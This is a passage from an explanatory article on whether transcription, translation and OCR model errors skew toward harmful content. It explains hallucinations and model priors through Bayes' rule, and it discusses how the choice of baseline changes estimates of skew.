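# Do errors in transcription, translation and summarization skew toward harmful content?

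## Faithful tasks and the ways they fail

Automatic transcription, machine translation and summarization are faithful tasks, meaning that the source (the audio or text given to the program) determines what the correct output is. A transcript should contain the words the speaker said, a translation should carry the source's meaning into another language, and a summary should shorten a document without adding to it. Organizations now use these programs in settings where mistakes can have serious consequences, including healthcare, probation and law enforcement (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026, *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system*). Some errors contain violence, profanity or stereotypes that were not in the source, and researchers disagree about how much to infer from these errors.

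The source limits the output to a set of acceptable versions that differ in small ways, rather than fixing a single one. A typist can write "gonna" or "going to", most sentences have several good translations, and two careful people will pick different facts for a summary. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) draw nearly the same distinction in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They class translation and summarization as "directed" generation, where the output is a constrained transformation of the input, and contrast it with open-ended generation, such as continuing a story, where many different continuations would do. Summarization allows the most variation of the three faithful tasks. As *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out, a document holds more than its summary can, so the model has to select, and leaving something out is often correct.

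Harmful content in a transcript can be checked against the recording, whereas open-ended writing has no such source. A stabbing is acceptable in a crime story that a user asked for, but in the transcript of a cooking class it is an error unless the recording contains one. Leaving out harmful content that is in the recording is also an error, so a faithful transcript of a threatening phone call includes the threat.

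### From source to text

Much of the research on invented transcripts concerns Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes its design, which can be summarized in four steps.

1. The software cuts the recording into 30-second pieces and turns each into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong the sound is at each pitch from moment to moment.
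2. A neural network, the encoder, converts the chart into a long series of numbers that represent the sounds in their context.
3. A second network, the decoder, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A token is a word or a piece of one: *Transfer Learning from Whisper for Microscopic Intelligibility Prediction* (2024) gives the example of "enjoyed", which can be the two tokens "enjoy" and "ed".
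4. The software picks a token, usually a highly probable one, adds it to the text and runs the decoder again, until the decoder produces a token that marks the end.

The probabilities in step 3 depend on the encoded audio and also on the tokens already written. The probability of a whole transcript is therefore a product:

P(text | source) = P(token 1 | source) × P(token 2 | source, token 1) × P(token 3 | source, tokens 1 and 2) × …

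A model of this type always uses both the audio and what it has learned about which text tends to come next. Radford and colleagues call their decoder an "audio-conditional language model", meaning a predictor of text that also receives sound. They gave it earlier stretches of the transcript during training, hoping that it would use them to resolve unclear audio. Text can therefore end up in a transcript partly because of the model's prior, which is the technical term for how likely the model treats a piece of text as being before it takes the audio into account.

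Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much English-to-French translation models rely on the source sentence and how much on the translation so far. Their method divides the credit for each predicted token among the source tokens and the tokens already written, with the shares adding up to one. The first token depends only on the source. After that, the source's share shrinks as the translation gets longer. When they started the output with words from an unrelated sentence, the source's share fell sharply at every position, even if they used only one unrelated token. An early mistake can therefore do more damage than its length suggests, because the model predicts every later token partly from it.

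Translation models with an encoder and a decoder work like Whisper, but take in a sentence instead of audio. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, usually has no separate encoder. It reads the instruction and the source as one text and continues that text, again token by token. Such models now do serious translation work. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had them produce a pool of candidate translations for each passage and then judge the candidates in pairs. After initial training on large text collections, these models usually go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and avoid harmful output.

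Some speech systems don't write token by token. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) models label short slices of sound directly, and no label depends on the labels before it. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 speech systems. In its March 2026 results, the most accurate open systems write token by token, and the best CTC model ranks 34th. The gap has since narrowed, and *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) reports a CTC model only 0.7% behind the leader in accuracy.

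### Substitutions, omissions and hallucinations

Suppose a speaker says, "My brother shut the window because of the rain." A transcript that reads "My brother shot the window because of the rain" contains a substitution error, where a wrong word replaces the right one. The wrong word often sounds similar or has a related meaning. "My brother shut the window" contains an omission, where part of the source is missing. "My brother shut the window because of the rain. He never came home again" contains a hallucination, which is output text with no basis in the source.

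Most errors in ordinary transcription are substitutions and omissions. Harrington and colleagues classified 1,341 errors that a Whisper variant made on recordings of thirteen young British men. Of these, 59% were substitutions, about 37% were omissions, and only one resembled a hallucination. The variant's developers had built it to hallucinate less, so hallucinations are probably more common in speech recognition generally.

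Each field distinguishes substitutions from hallucinations differently. For speech, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, told annotators to mark text as hallucinated if it has "no phonetic correspondence" with the audio. By that rule, "shot" for "shut" is a substitution, however alarming it looks. Sound is no help in translation, so Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *HalOmi*, had annotators look for a link in meaning. Annotators considered whether any source word falls into the same general category as the wrong word, whether it has any semantic connection with it, and whether they could think of a reasonable story for how one led to the other. If all three answers are no, the error is a hallucination. Work on summaries often uses the word more broadly. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counts "extrinsic" hallucinations, which have no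 basis in the document, but also "intrinsic" ones, which garble facts that are in the document and so are closer to substitutions.

Models also sometimes get stuck in loops, repeating a word or phrase over and over. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) counts these loops as hallucinations, while Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, keep them separate and reserve "hallucination" for fluent text unrelated to the audio. Loops mostly repeat harmless words, so a study that counts them as hallucinations will tend to report a lower share of harmful ones. Hallucinations are easiest to identify in audio with no speech, where, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes, the correct transcript is empty and any text is a hallucination.

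Fluent errors are hard to catch because readers have to compare them with the source, which they usually don't have or can't understand. A garbled sentence is recognizably wrong without the source. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the transcription error "orchestra violence". A reader can work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins", but couldn't work out from an invented sentence that the speaker had been silent.

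An experiment in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this some support. Researchers showed 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington short Spanish messages with English translations, some of them faulty. Visitors with some Spanish noticed clumsy translations, such as "bristle instrument" for a string instrument, but missed fluent ones with the wrong meaning. Visitors with no Spanish noticed neither, and only the 36 who knew Spanish well caught both. The errors were small mistranslations, not invented passages, so the result applies to hallucinations only by analogy.

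Substitutions can be just as hard to notice. In the recordings that Harrington and colleagues studied, 26.5% of substitutions made sense in context and sounded like the real words, but changed the meaning. For example, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". The three linguists missed several of the system's errors in their first rounds of checking.

Word error rate, the standard accuracy score, doesn't measure whether errors skew toward harmful content either. It adds up the wrong, missing and extra words and divides by the number of words in a correct transcript. Harrington and colleagues show that turning "I was at home" into "I was home" or into "I was not at home" gives the same 25% error rate. A system could introduce a threat with every error and score the same as one that made as many harmless errors.

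### What counts as harmful

Salient harmful content is an umbrella term for three kinds of material.

The first is taboo or toxic words, such as profanities, slurs, insults and pornographic terms. These are the easiest to count, because a program can check text against a list. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) compiled such lists for 200 languages, with a median of 143 entries per list. Researchers use them to find toxicity in a translation that is absent from the source, which *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) calls added toxicity. Lists can't catch harm that lies in the meaning of a sentence instead of in one of its words.

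The second kind is violent, sexual or threatening content, which often uses only ordinary vocabulary. Studies differ on what they count as harmful. Koenecke and colleagues include any invented portrayal of physical violence or death. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) reproduces toxicity guidelines that cover language that threatens or bullies people, but the annotators agreed to exclude descriptions of violence like those in news reports. An invented sentence about a murder would therefore count as harmful in the first study but not in the second.

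*A Survey on Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines stereotypes as recurrent, socially constructed associations that ascribe fixed characteristics to people because of their group. They can be expressed without rude words, and *ToxiGen* (2022) notes that they can even sound positive. In *Social Bias Probing* (2023), a hate-speech classifier flagged 974 of 11,349 statements of harmful stereotypes, or under 9%.

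The sentence "He waited behind the door with a knife until she came home" is threatening, but it contains no word that belongs on a toxicity list and attributes nothing to any social group. "Where is my damn umbrella?" contains a mild taboo word but no threat. A translation that turns a nurse of unstated sex into "she" may be perfectly polite and still fit a stereotype better than the source did. A model could easily add one of these kinds of content without the others, so counting swearwords is a poor way to detect added threats or stereotypes.

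### The claim, taken apart

People who say that AI errors lean toward harm are usually making three claims at once:

1. Harmful errors occur.
2. They occur more often than a fair baseline predicts, a baseline being the share of harmful content to expect if harm played no part in which errors happen.
3. They do so because charged content is over-represented in the training data, or because the model has over-learned it.

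One verified example is enough to establish the first claim, and there are many. In a recording that Koenecke and colleagues used, a speaker described a father climbing a tree to fetch a cat called Fluffy. Whisper transcribed this correctly and then added a sentence in which "the others" sat next to the girl and "fondled her".

No number of examples can establish the second claim, because it is about a rate. Imagine 2,000 transcription errors, of which 40, or 2%, put a violent word where there was none. If about 2% of the words that could plausibly have appeared where the errors occurred are violent, the errors don't skew toward violence. If the figure is 0.5%, violent words appear four times as often as expected. The 40 examples would look the same in either case. Collections of examples are also skewed by what people bother to mention. People are more likely to mention "gum" transcribed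 as "gun", which Harrington and colleagues cite, than the reverse, but a fair count needs both. Dull errors also tend to go unmentioned, even when they are common. Barański and colleagues found that the most frequent inventions across seven speech models were phrases like "you", "thank you" and "okay".

Even a well-measured excess wouldn't establish the third claim, because it could have other causes. Violent words might have more sound-alikes than other words do. Or the recordings might be about fires and rescues, so that a careful human guessing at a mumbled word would also guess something grim. The third claim also combines two explanations. Over-representation means that charged content is more common in the training text than in the material the model later processes. Over-learning means that the model produces such content more readily than its frequency in training would warrant. Distinguishing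 them requires evidence about the training data or, better, a comparison of models that differ only in their training data. Finding no excess wouldn't refute the third claim's mechanism either, since training text could make a model favor violent wording while post-training roughly cancels the effect.

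## How a model's expectations enter its output

Someone who half-hears a word on a recording weighs the sound against what the speaker was likely to say. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, puts that weighing into a formula that fits any faithful task:

P(output | source) ∝ P(source | output) × P(output)

The left side is the probability of an output given the source. On the right, P(source | output) expresses the source evidence, which is how likely the recording would be to sound like this if the speaker had said these words. Statisticians call this the likelihood. P(output) is the prior, the probability of the words before the recording is considered. The formula uses ∝, "is proportional to", because the products still need scaling so that the probabilities of all candidate outputs add up to one.

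Older speech recognizers had a separate component for each factor, one for sound and one for text. Whisper and other end-to-end models learn the left side of the formula directly, so the split is a way of analyzing them rather than a description of their parts. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derive predictions about large language models (LLMs) from the formula, but add that they "do not claim that LLMs actually compute a likelihood and prior". Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue that a Bayesian analysis helps even when a system only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because the system's departures from the ideal show what else needs explaining.

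### Corn, porn and the likeliest word

Suppose a speaker on a poor recording says "I love corn". The sound favors "corn" over "porn" by 3 to 1, but the words "I love" favor "porn" over "corn" by 5 to 1. (These are illustrative figures, though a real language model, BERT, does have a preference for "porn" over "corn".) Multiplying the two ratios gives the odds:

"porn" : "corn" = 1/3 × 5/1 = 5/3

So "porn" gets a probability of 5/8, even though the sound favored "corn". If a clearer recording favored "corn" by 100 to 1, the overall odds would be 20 to 1 for "corn". The prior makes the wrong word more likely than the right one only when it favors the wrong word more strongly than the source favors the right one.

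The output also depends on how the software chooses a word. It gets this recording wrong 62.5% of the time if it draws a word at random according to the probabilities, and every time if it always chooses the most likely word. Most transcription and translation programs output the most likely text, or something close to it.

This policy is sensible for accuracy, but it has an odd effect on the errors. If the model's probabilities are accurate, then out of 1,000 recordings as ambiguous as this one, the speakers said "porn" in 625 and "corn" in 375.

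| How the software picks | Correct | "Corn" printed as "porn" | "Porn" printed as "corn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest word | 625 | 375 | 0 |
| At random, by probability | about 531 | about 234 | about 234 |

The model's expectations are correct and are the same in both rows. Random picking makes more errors, but it wrongly adds "porn" as often as it wrongly leaves it out. Always picking the likeliest word makes fewer errors, but all of them add "porn".

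The same policy can also remove charged words. If "porn" had a probability of 40% in all of these recordings, the software would never print it, and every error would be a spoken "porn" transcribed as another word. A swearword that is usually the model's second guess will rarely appear in the output.

Finding the most likely complete text is harder than finding the most likely next word, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length and a less likely first word can begin the most likely text. Many programs use a shortcut called beam search, which keeps, say, five partial texts and extends each with several possible next tokens. It ranks the results by overall probability, keeps the top five and repeats until the texts are complete. It then outputs the top-ranked text.

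*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gave an early measurement of this kind of exaggeration. The researchers trained a program to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking photographs in the training set, but the program labeled the cook as a man in only 16% of the cooking photographs it was given afterwards. The program always chose the highest-scoring combination of labels, so it would tend to choose "woman" when the picture was ambiguous. When the researchers required its totals to stay close to the training proportions, men rose to 20% of cooks, with almost no loss of accuracy.

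Across 212 activities, the imbalance grew by 5 percentage points on average, but it grew in only about 46% of them. Picking the top score may not fully explain the increase, since a model can also learn scores that are already exaggerated.

### Tasks with one right answer

It is reasonable for a model to rely partly on its expectations when a word is unclear. A stricter test uses tasks in which the source fully determines the answer, so expectations shouldn't matter. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve. One was decoding rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet.

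The researchers varied how probable the correct answer was. They started with 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones to get sentences like "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", then shuffled those to get sentences like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The cipher is equally easy to undo in each case, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences correctly and only 13% of the improbable ones. When it had to put a reversed list of words back in order, it scored 97% on the probable sentences and 53% on the improbable ones.

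Bayes' rule explains why this can happen. A model estimates the likelihood imperfectly, so it gives some probability to a few wrong answers whose likelihood should in principle be zero. If one of them is much more ordinary than the right answer, its higher prior can lead the model to choose it. With a perfect estimate, the prior would not affect the answer.

This explanation is easier to test because it predicts particular mistakes. The researchers replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with a similarly spelled but unlikely word, then enciphered the sentence. When decoding, both models produced the original word more often than the unlikely one that had been enciphered. They changed "owl" to "own" in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", "otters" to "others" in a plan to collaborate with otters, and "a very beige responsibility" to "a very big responsibility". These errors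 are harmless, and they are the closest equivalents in the study to substitution errors in a transcript.

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the study, covers five models. The probability of the output had a significant effect on scores in all but two of the combinations of model and task. One exception was a model that failed every cipher question, so its score could not fall any lower. The probability of the input had little or no effect on most tasks. This difference gives reason to doubt that improbable sentences are simply harder to process, whether as input or output.

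Memorization is another possible explanation. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found that GPT-4o decoded every message in a cipher that shifts letters by three places when the answer was ordinary English, but only 28% when the answer consisted of nonsense words. They suggest that the model had memorized the enciphered forms of common words. Memorization may well explain part of the gap in cipher tasks, but GPT-4's accuracy also fell in word reversal, which involves no cipher.

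The models did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, is popular online for hiding spoilers. Rot-12 is no more complex but over 100 times rarer. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three most common shifts and under 3% on all the others. McCoy and colleagues attribute the gap to noisier likelihood estimates on rare tasks, which give the prior more influence. If that is right, a translation model should rely more on its expectations in languages for which it had little training text.

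Models that work through a problem in steps before answering do better. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first such model. o1 decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. It also used more tokens when the answer was improbable. The researchers suggest that the prior could affect the output as the model generates text, as in other models, or as it chooses between lines of reasoning, if it favors those that lead to plausible-looking answers.

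### Weak and blank sources

As the source gets less informative, the likelihoods of different outputs move closer together. If they become equal, P(source | output) is the same for every candidate and drops out of the comparison:

P(output | source) = P(output)

When a model cannot read its input at all, only its prior expectations shape the output. GPT-4 came close to this limit on rot-10, a rare cipher that it could hardly read. Given an enciphered sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a university, it produced the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Its other answers included a popular motivational saying and a version of the sentence about the quick brown fox. McCoy and colleagues point out that famous quotations are what one would expect from a system that is effectively drawing from its prior. *Rashid* (2026) found similar behavior in GPT-5.1, a more recent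 model, which consistently guessed English when asked to identify the language of enciphered Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French.

Researchers can measure a model's prior by giving it input that favors no particular answer. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes giving models random strings of letters, presented as cipher text, and asking how far the letters had been shifted. Every shift is equally plausible, so any consistent preference must come from the model.

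Silence is excellent evidence that a transcript should be empty, so a silent recording isn't quite a blank source. A model that has learned this should write nothing. If a model invents text over silence, either it hasn't learned this or it has learned to associate silence with something else.

Most real sources lie somewhere between clear and blank. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested that range with DeepSeek-OCR, which transcribes images of pages. The model compresses each page into image tokens, with a limit that depends on the mode. The researchers gave it ordinary text, text with absurd words swapped in ("breadflutter" for "butterfly") and strings of random letters.

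| Mode | Ordinary text | Absurd words | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (fewest image tokens) | 88.0% | 76.8% | 19.8% |
| Small | 95.2% | 91.6% | 42.1% |
| Base (most image tokens) | 97.9% | 97.3% | 61.7% |

Absurd words lowered the model's average precision by 11 points in the mode with the least visual detail and by less than one point in the mode with the most, as expected from Bayes' rule. In one error, the model transcribed "Squeaker" as "Square". PaddleOCR-v5, which separates recognizing characters from interpreting language, still scored 89.5% on the random letters, so the letters were legible.

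Liang and colleagues conclude that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in its compressed modes comes from guessing text from linguistic context. They call this "linguistic hallucination", which is too harsh, because a guess that matches the page is a correct transcription, and most of the guesses on ordinary pages matched. The guesses are less reliable on unusual material. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), which examines transcriptions of historical Uruguayan documents, similarly argues that using linguistic context helps models on clean modern pages but may hurt them on badly degraded old ones.

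### Where the effect stands in newer models

The bias toward expected text persists in models from 2025 and 2026, but its size varies widely, and at least one model showed no sign of it in a large test. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 systems to transcribe pages in which they had scrambled the letters of some words, such as "sdanartd" for "standard". The letters were legible, so a faithful transcript would keep the misspellings.

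The researchers then examined the errors each system made on scrambled English words. In olmOCR-2, a model specialized for documents, 59% of these errors restored the normal word, compared with 24% in GPT-5.4-mini and 0% in Gemini-3-Flash and in two traditional programs that recognize text character by character. Errors were rare, however. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, got about 3.4% of scrambled words wrong, so it restored the normal word in under 1% of cases.

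Lee and colleagues attribute the differences to how strongly each type of system relies on learned language. Gemini-3-Flash complicates that explanation because it is a general-purpose model trained on a broad range of text, yet it restored nothing. A model can evidently have strong expectations and still copy what is on the page. The study mostly covers smaller and faster models, so it gives little indication of how the largest ones behave.

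Qwen3-VL-4B replaced altered text with a likely word only when the text resembled a real word. In a single-word test, it restored about 5% of scrambled words, but none in which random letters had replaced the original ones. Short words were the most vulnerable because more real words are spelled like them: the model restored up to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. It also gave the altered words more attention than normal ones, so it seems to have detected the change and still corrected it.

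Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, found the same kind of override in an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. When asked to decode a word letter by letter, the model correctly listed i, n, f, i, d, e, l, but then gave the answer as "infield", a more common word.

The researchers tried to reduce the prior's influence. Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt raised accuracy from 11.5% to 49.2% at counting letters and from 12.8% to 46.3% at forming acronyms, but only from 31.9% to 34.5% on the cipher. Retraining a single layer of the network raised accuracy to 72% at counting letters, almost 100% at forming acronyms and 99% on the cipher, when tested on answers that had not appeared in the retraining. Some layers tracked the model's prior on nearly every question, while others didn't track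 it at all. So the prior may be roughly localized to certain layers in this model, although attempts to remove it with a simple adjustment to the network's internal signals failed.

Using more tokens doesn't always remove the effect of a model's expectations. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) reports that GPT-5 used more tokens on short programs in an unexpected notation than on the same programs in the standard notation, but still scored lower.

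Not every copying error comes from a prior. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), Wen, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce long strings of two symbols, such as zeros and ones. All three failed on a substantial share of the strings, and did worse when the strings were more repetitive. The researchers attribute this to how models keep track of position. A model seems to search for an earlier stretch that resembles what it has just written and continue from there, so it loses its place when many stretches look alike. A copying error is therefore good evidence of a prior only if it moves toward something the model independently favors.

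### Three meanings of "prior"

People use "prior" for at least three different things, which lead to different errors.

The simplest source of a model's expectations is how common a word or number is in general. "Own" is more common than "owl" in ordinary text, and 30 is more common than 29. Ku and colleagues note that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30, and 17% when there were 29.

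A model can also learn to pair a particular kind of input with a particular text. Whisper sometimes transcribes silence as the kind of sign-off that ends an online video. Such phrases are rare in speech overall, so their general frequency can't explain the error. Whisper has apparently learned that they go with silence. This pairing enters the formula through P(source | output), because silence is likely where there is a sign-off, so it isn't strictly a prior.

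Written context can also influence a model's word choice. When GPT-4 decoded a rare cipher, "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" became "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", but the instructions were about ciphers, and words on that subject entered the answer. Lee and colleagues saw a comparable error in page transcription, where Qwen3-VL-4B sometimes replaced an altered word with a prominent word from elsewhere on the page.

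Post-training adds preferences that may not match the frequencies in the training text. A model that has learned to avoid offensive output may give "porn" a low probability however often the word appeared. If post-training makes "porn" 20 times less likely relative to "corn", the odds in the example above change from 5 to 3 for "porn" to 12 to 1 for "corn", and the error disappears. But if a speaker does say "I love porn", and the sound favors "porn" by 3 to 1, the penalty lowers the odds for the correct word from 15 to 1 to 3 to 4, and the software prints "corn". McCoy and colleagues left this stage of training out of their analysis, so their predictions cover only what a model learns from predicting text. Some later studies of summaries and retellings find emotional content muted, which such a preference might explain.

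Different experiments can distinguish these three influences. The effect of general frequency should still appear when the model has no source, while the effect of a learned pairing should change with the condition, for example when traffic noise replaces silence. Researchers can look for preferences from post-training by comparing the same model before and after that stage.

### What the mechanism predicts

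A model's expectations pull its errors toward whatever is common in the context, which is mostly mundane. For example, "chanted" becomes "changed" and "otters" becomes "others". Llama 3 wrote the baseball term "infield" in place of a word with hostile religious overtones. But some errors are alarming, as when GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

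Errors skew toward harm only if, where the source is unclear, the model's top guess is charged wording more often than the baseline allows. Bayes' rule doesn't imply this, and it could be true for one kind of recording and false for another. For example, a model might transcribe "corn" as "porn" after "I love", but the same mechanism would turn a spoken "porn" into "corn" after "the farmer drove past a field of".

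## What counts as a disproportionate share

Anyone who says that errors lean toward harm needs two figures: the share of errors that are harmful, and a baseline to compare it with. The skew is the ratio between them:

skew = P(harmful | error) / P(harmful | baseline)

A ratio of 1 means no skew, and a ratio of 2 means harmful content is twice as common among the errors as the baseline predicts.

Koenecke and colleagues put 19% of Whisper's invented passages in a category for violence. If the right baseline is 5%, that share is 3.8 times the expected one, which is a large skew. If the right baseline is 20%, the ratio is 0.95, slightly less violence than expected. Two people who agree on every example and count can still disagree about skew because they are assuming different baselines without stating them.

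Both shares have to use the same unit. Suppose 1% of the words in ordinary speech are violent and 19% of invented passages contain a violent word. Dividing 19 by 1 would overstate the difference, because a passage contains many words and only one of them has to be violent. If passages are 20 words long and violent words fall at random, about 18% of ordinary passages (1 − 0.99²⁰) would contain at least one, which makes the ratio close to 1. Violent words tend to cluster in real speech, which would lower the 18%, so it is safer to split correct text into passages of the same length and count how many contain a violent word.

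Small samples add uncertainty. If 19 errors out of 100 are violent, the true share could plausibly be between 13% and 28%. The ratio to a 5% baseline would still be at least 2.5, but the ratio to a 20% baseline could be from about 0.6 to 1.4.

### Choosing a baseline

There are at least five reasonable things to compare errors with, and they answer different questions.

| Compare harmful errors with | A ratio above 1 would mean |
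|---|---|
| Harmful content in the sources | Errors are more harmful than the material the model was given |
| Harmful content in correct outputs | The model's wrong text is more harmful than its right text |
| Harmful content in the training data | The model produces harm more readily than its training text did |
| Harmful options among the plausible wrong answers | The model picks harmful wrong answers more often than their number warrants |
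| Errors in the reverse direction | The model turns harmless words into harmful ones more readily than the opposite |

For people who use the output, the natural baseline is the source. A parent who turns on captions for a cartoon wants them to contain no more swearing than the cartoon does. But comparing errors with the whole source is a poor way to tell whether the model is biased toward harmful content, because errors aren't spread evenly across a recording. Suppose 5% of all the sentences in a set of emergency calls are violent, but 20% of the sentences that callers shout or sob are. If the model makes most of its mistakes on the shouted and sobbed sentences, even a careful person's wrong guesses at them would include a lot of violence. Comparing the errors only with the stretches of audio where they occurred removes part of the problem.

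Comparing a model's errors with its correct outputs can be badly misleading if the model tends to soften the speech it transcribes, even though the comparison seems fairer because both come from the same model and recordings. Suppose speakers say 10,000 words, of which 200 are charged. The model gets half of the charged words wrong and always replaces them with bland ones. It also gets 490 of the other 9,800 words wrong, and in 10 of those cases it writes a charged word. Charged words make up 1.7% of its errors (10 out of 590) but only 1.1% of its correct outputs (100 out of 9,410). The ratio is 1.6, which suggests a skew toward harm even though the model removed 100 charged words and added only 10. Measured against the sources, where 2% of words are charged, the ratio is 0.85.

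Comparing a model's errors with its training data can help explain why the errors are harmful. Suppose 8% of a model's invented sentences are violent, compared with 2% of the sentences in the recordings. If 8% of the training text was also violent, then violence is over-represented in the training data. If only 2% was, the model has over-learned it. Researchers rarely have the training data, and when they do, they need to use the relevant part. For example, Whisper's video sign-offs would look far too frequent compared with all of its training text, but the relevant measure is how often such phrases accompanied silence.

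Comparing errors with the plausible wrong answers comes closest to testing whether the model has a preference for harm, but it is hard to decide which wrong answers are plausible. Suppose a model could mishear "shut" as "shot", "shout", "sheet", "chute" or "shirt". One of the five is violent, so the baseline for this word is 20%. But in "My brother shut the window because of the rain", only "shot" leaves a grammatical sentence. If plausible means plausible in context, the baseline for this error is 100%, and the violent mistake is no evidence of a preference.

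If a language model judged which words fit the context, the baseline would include the expectations that the researcher wants to test. Human transcriptions of the same unclear audio are a better baseline. If people's wrong guesses are as grim as the transcription model's, the recordings probably explain the result. Neither baseline works well for invented passages, because there is no short list of things that a model might have written over a silence.

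Researchers can avoid the need for a list by taking a pair of similar words, one harmless and one taboo, and comparing how often each turns into the other. A tally of offensive insertions would miss the reverse error, in which a taboo word becomes a harmless one. Phone keyboards are notorious for changing a common swearword to "ducking", and Fortune (2023) quotes a technology reviewer's joke about Apple's autocorrect finally learning "the words you actually ducking use". For invented passages, the closest equivalent to a reverse error is leaving out a harmful passage that is in the source.

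A company deciding whether its captions are fit for children should compare them with the sources, because its concern is how much harmful content the children will see. Someone who suspects that the model itself tends toward harmful errors should compare those errors with plausible alternatives or with errors in the reverse direction. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same captions.

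### When the source is nearly clean

Children's videos, where researchers have found taboo words in automatic captions, show how far apart those verdicts can be. Imagine a collection of videos in which speakers say 2,000 harmless words that each have a taboo near-twin, as "corn" has "porn". They also say 10 of the taboo words. The model confuses the members of a pair 1% of the time, in both directions equally:

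Taboo words added: 2,000 × 1% = 20

Taboo words removed: 10 × 1% = 0.1

The captions end up with about 30 taboo words, compared with 10 in the videos, even though the model is as likely to turn a harmless word into a taboo one as the reverse. Taboo words make up 0.5% of the source words in these pairs and 99.5% of the words produced by errors, so the skew ratio against the source is about 200. The ratio against errors in the reverse direction is exactly 1, because 1% of harmless words became taboo and 1% of taboo words became harmless.

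The imbalance comes entirely from the material. If the same model captions crude stand-up comedy containing 2,000 taboo words and 10 harmless words that sound like them, a 1% error rate in each direction removes 20 taboo words and adds 0.1 on average. Critics might then say the captions were censored.

A model can even have a strong preference for harmless words and still make children's captions ruder. Suppose it turns harmless words into taboo ones 0.5% of the time and taboo words into harmless ones 10% of the time:

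| Material | Harmless → taboo | Taboo → harmless | Taboo words added | Taboo words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's videos, no preference | 1% | 1% | 20 | 0.1 |
| Crude comedy, no preference | 1% | 1% | 0.1 | 20 |
| Children's videos, model favors harmless words | 0.5% | 10% | 10 | 1 |

In the last case, the model is 20 times as likely to soften a given taboo word as to turn a given harmless word into a taboo one. It still adds ten taboo words for each one it removes, because harmless words outnumber taboo ones by 200 to 1 in these videos. Additions and removals would balance only if softening were 200 times as likely. A platform that wants clean captions for children may therefore have to make its model transcribe swearing quite inaccurately, which would be a bad setting for court recordings.

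To test whether a model is biased toward harmless or taboo words, a researcher has to remove the imbalance between them in the audio. One way is to record 1,000 harmless words and a similar-sounding taboo word for each, with the same speakers, microphones and background noise. Equal audio quality matters because people often mutter or shout swearwords, and broadcasters bleep them. The surrounding sentence should favor neither word, as in "The next word is corn."

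With a 1% error rate in both directions, the researcher would expect about 10 errors each way. A split of 12 to 8 could easily happen by chance. If 30 harmless words became taboo and 10 taboo words became harmless, chance would be a poor explanation, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 450 tries if both directions were equally likely.

An even split of errors can still reflect a bias toward taboo words. Most taboo words are rarer in everyday speech than the harmless words they sound like, so a model that reflects everyday usage should favor the harmless word when the sound is unclear. The researcher can check for this bias by adding pairs of harmless words with the same difference in frequency, such as "own" and "owl". If the model replaces the common word with the rare one more often in the taboo pairs than in the harmless pairs, something about the taboo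 words other than their frequency is causing the difference.

The test could also be repeated with sentences that favor one word. A model that treats "corn" and "porn" alike after "The next word is" might still output "porn" after "I love". This preference would depend on context and would appear in recordings with many such phrases.

### How harmful errors are overcounted

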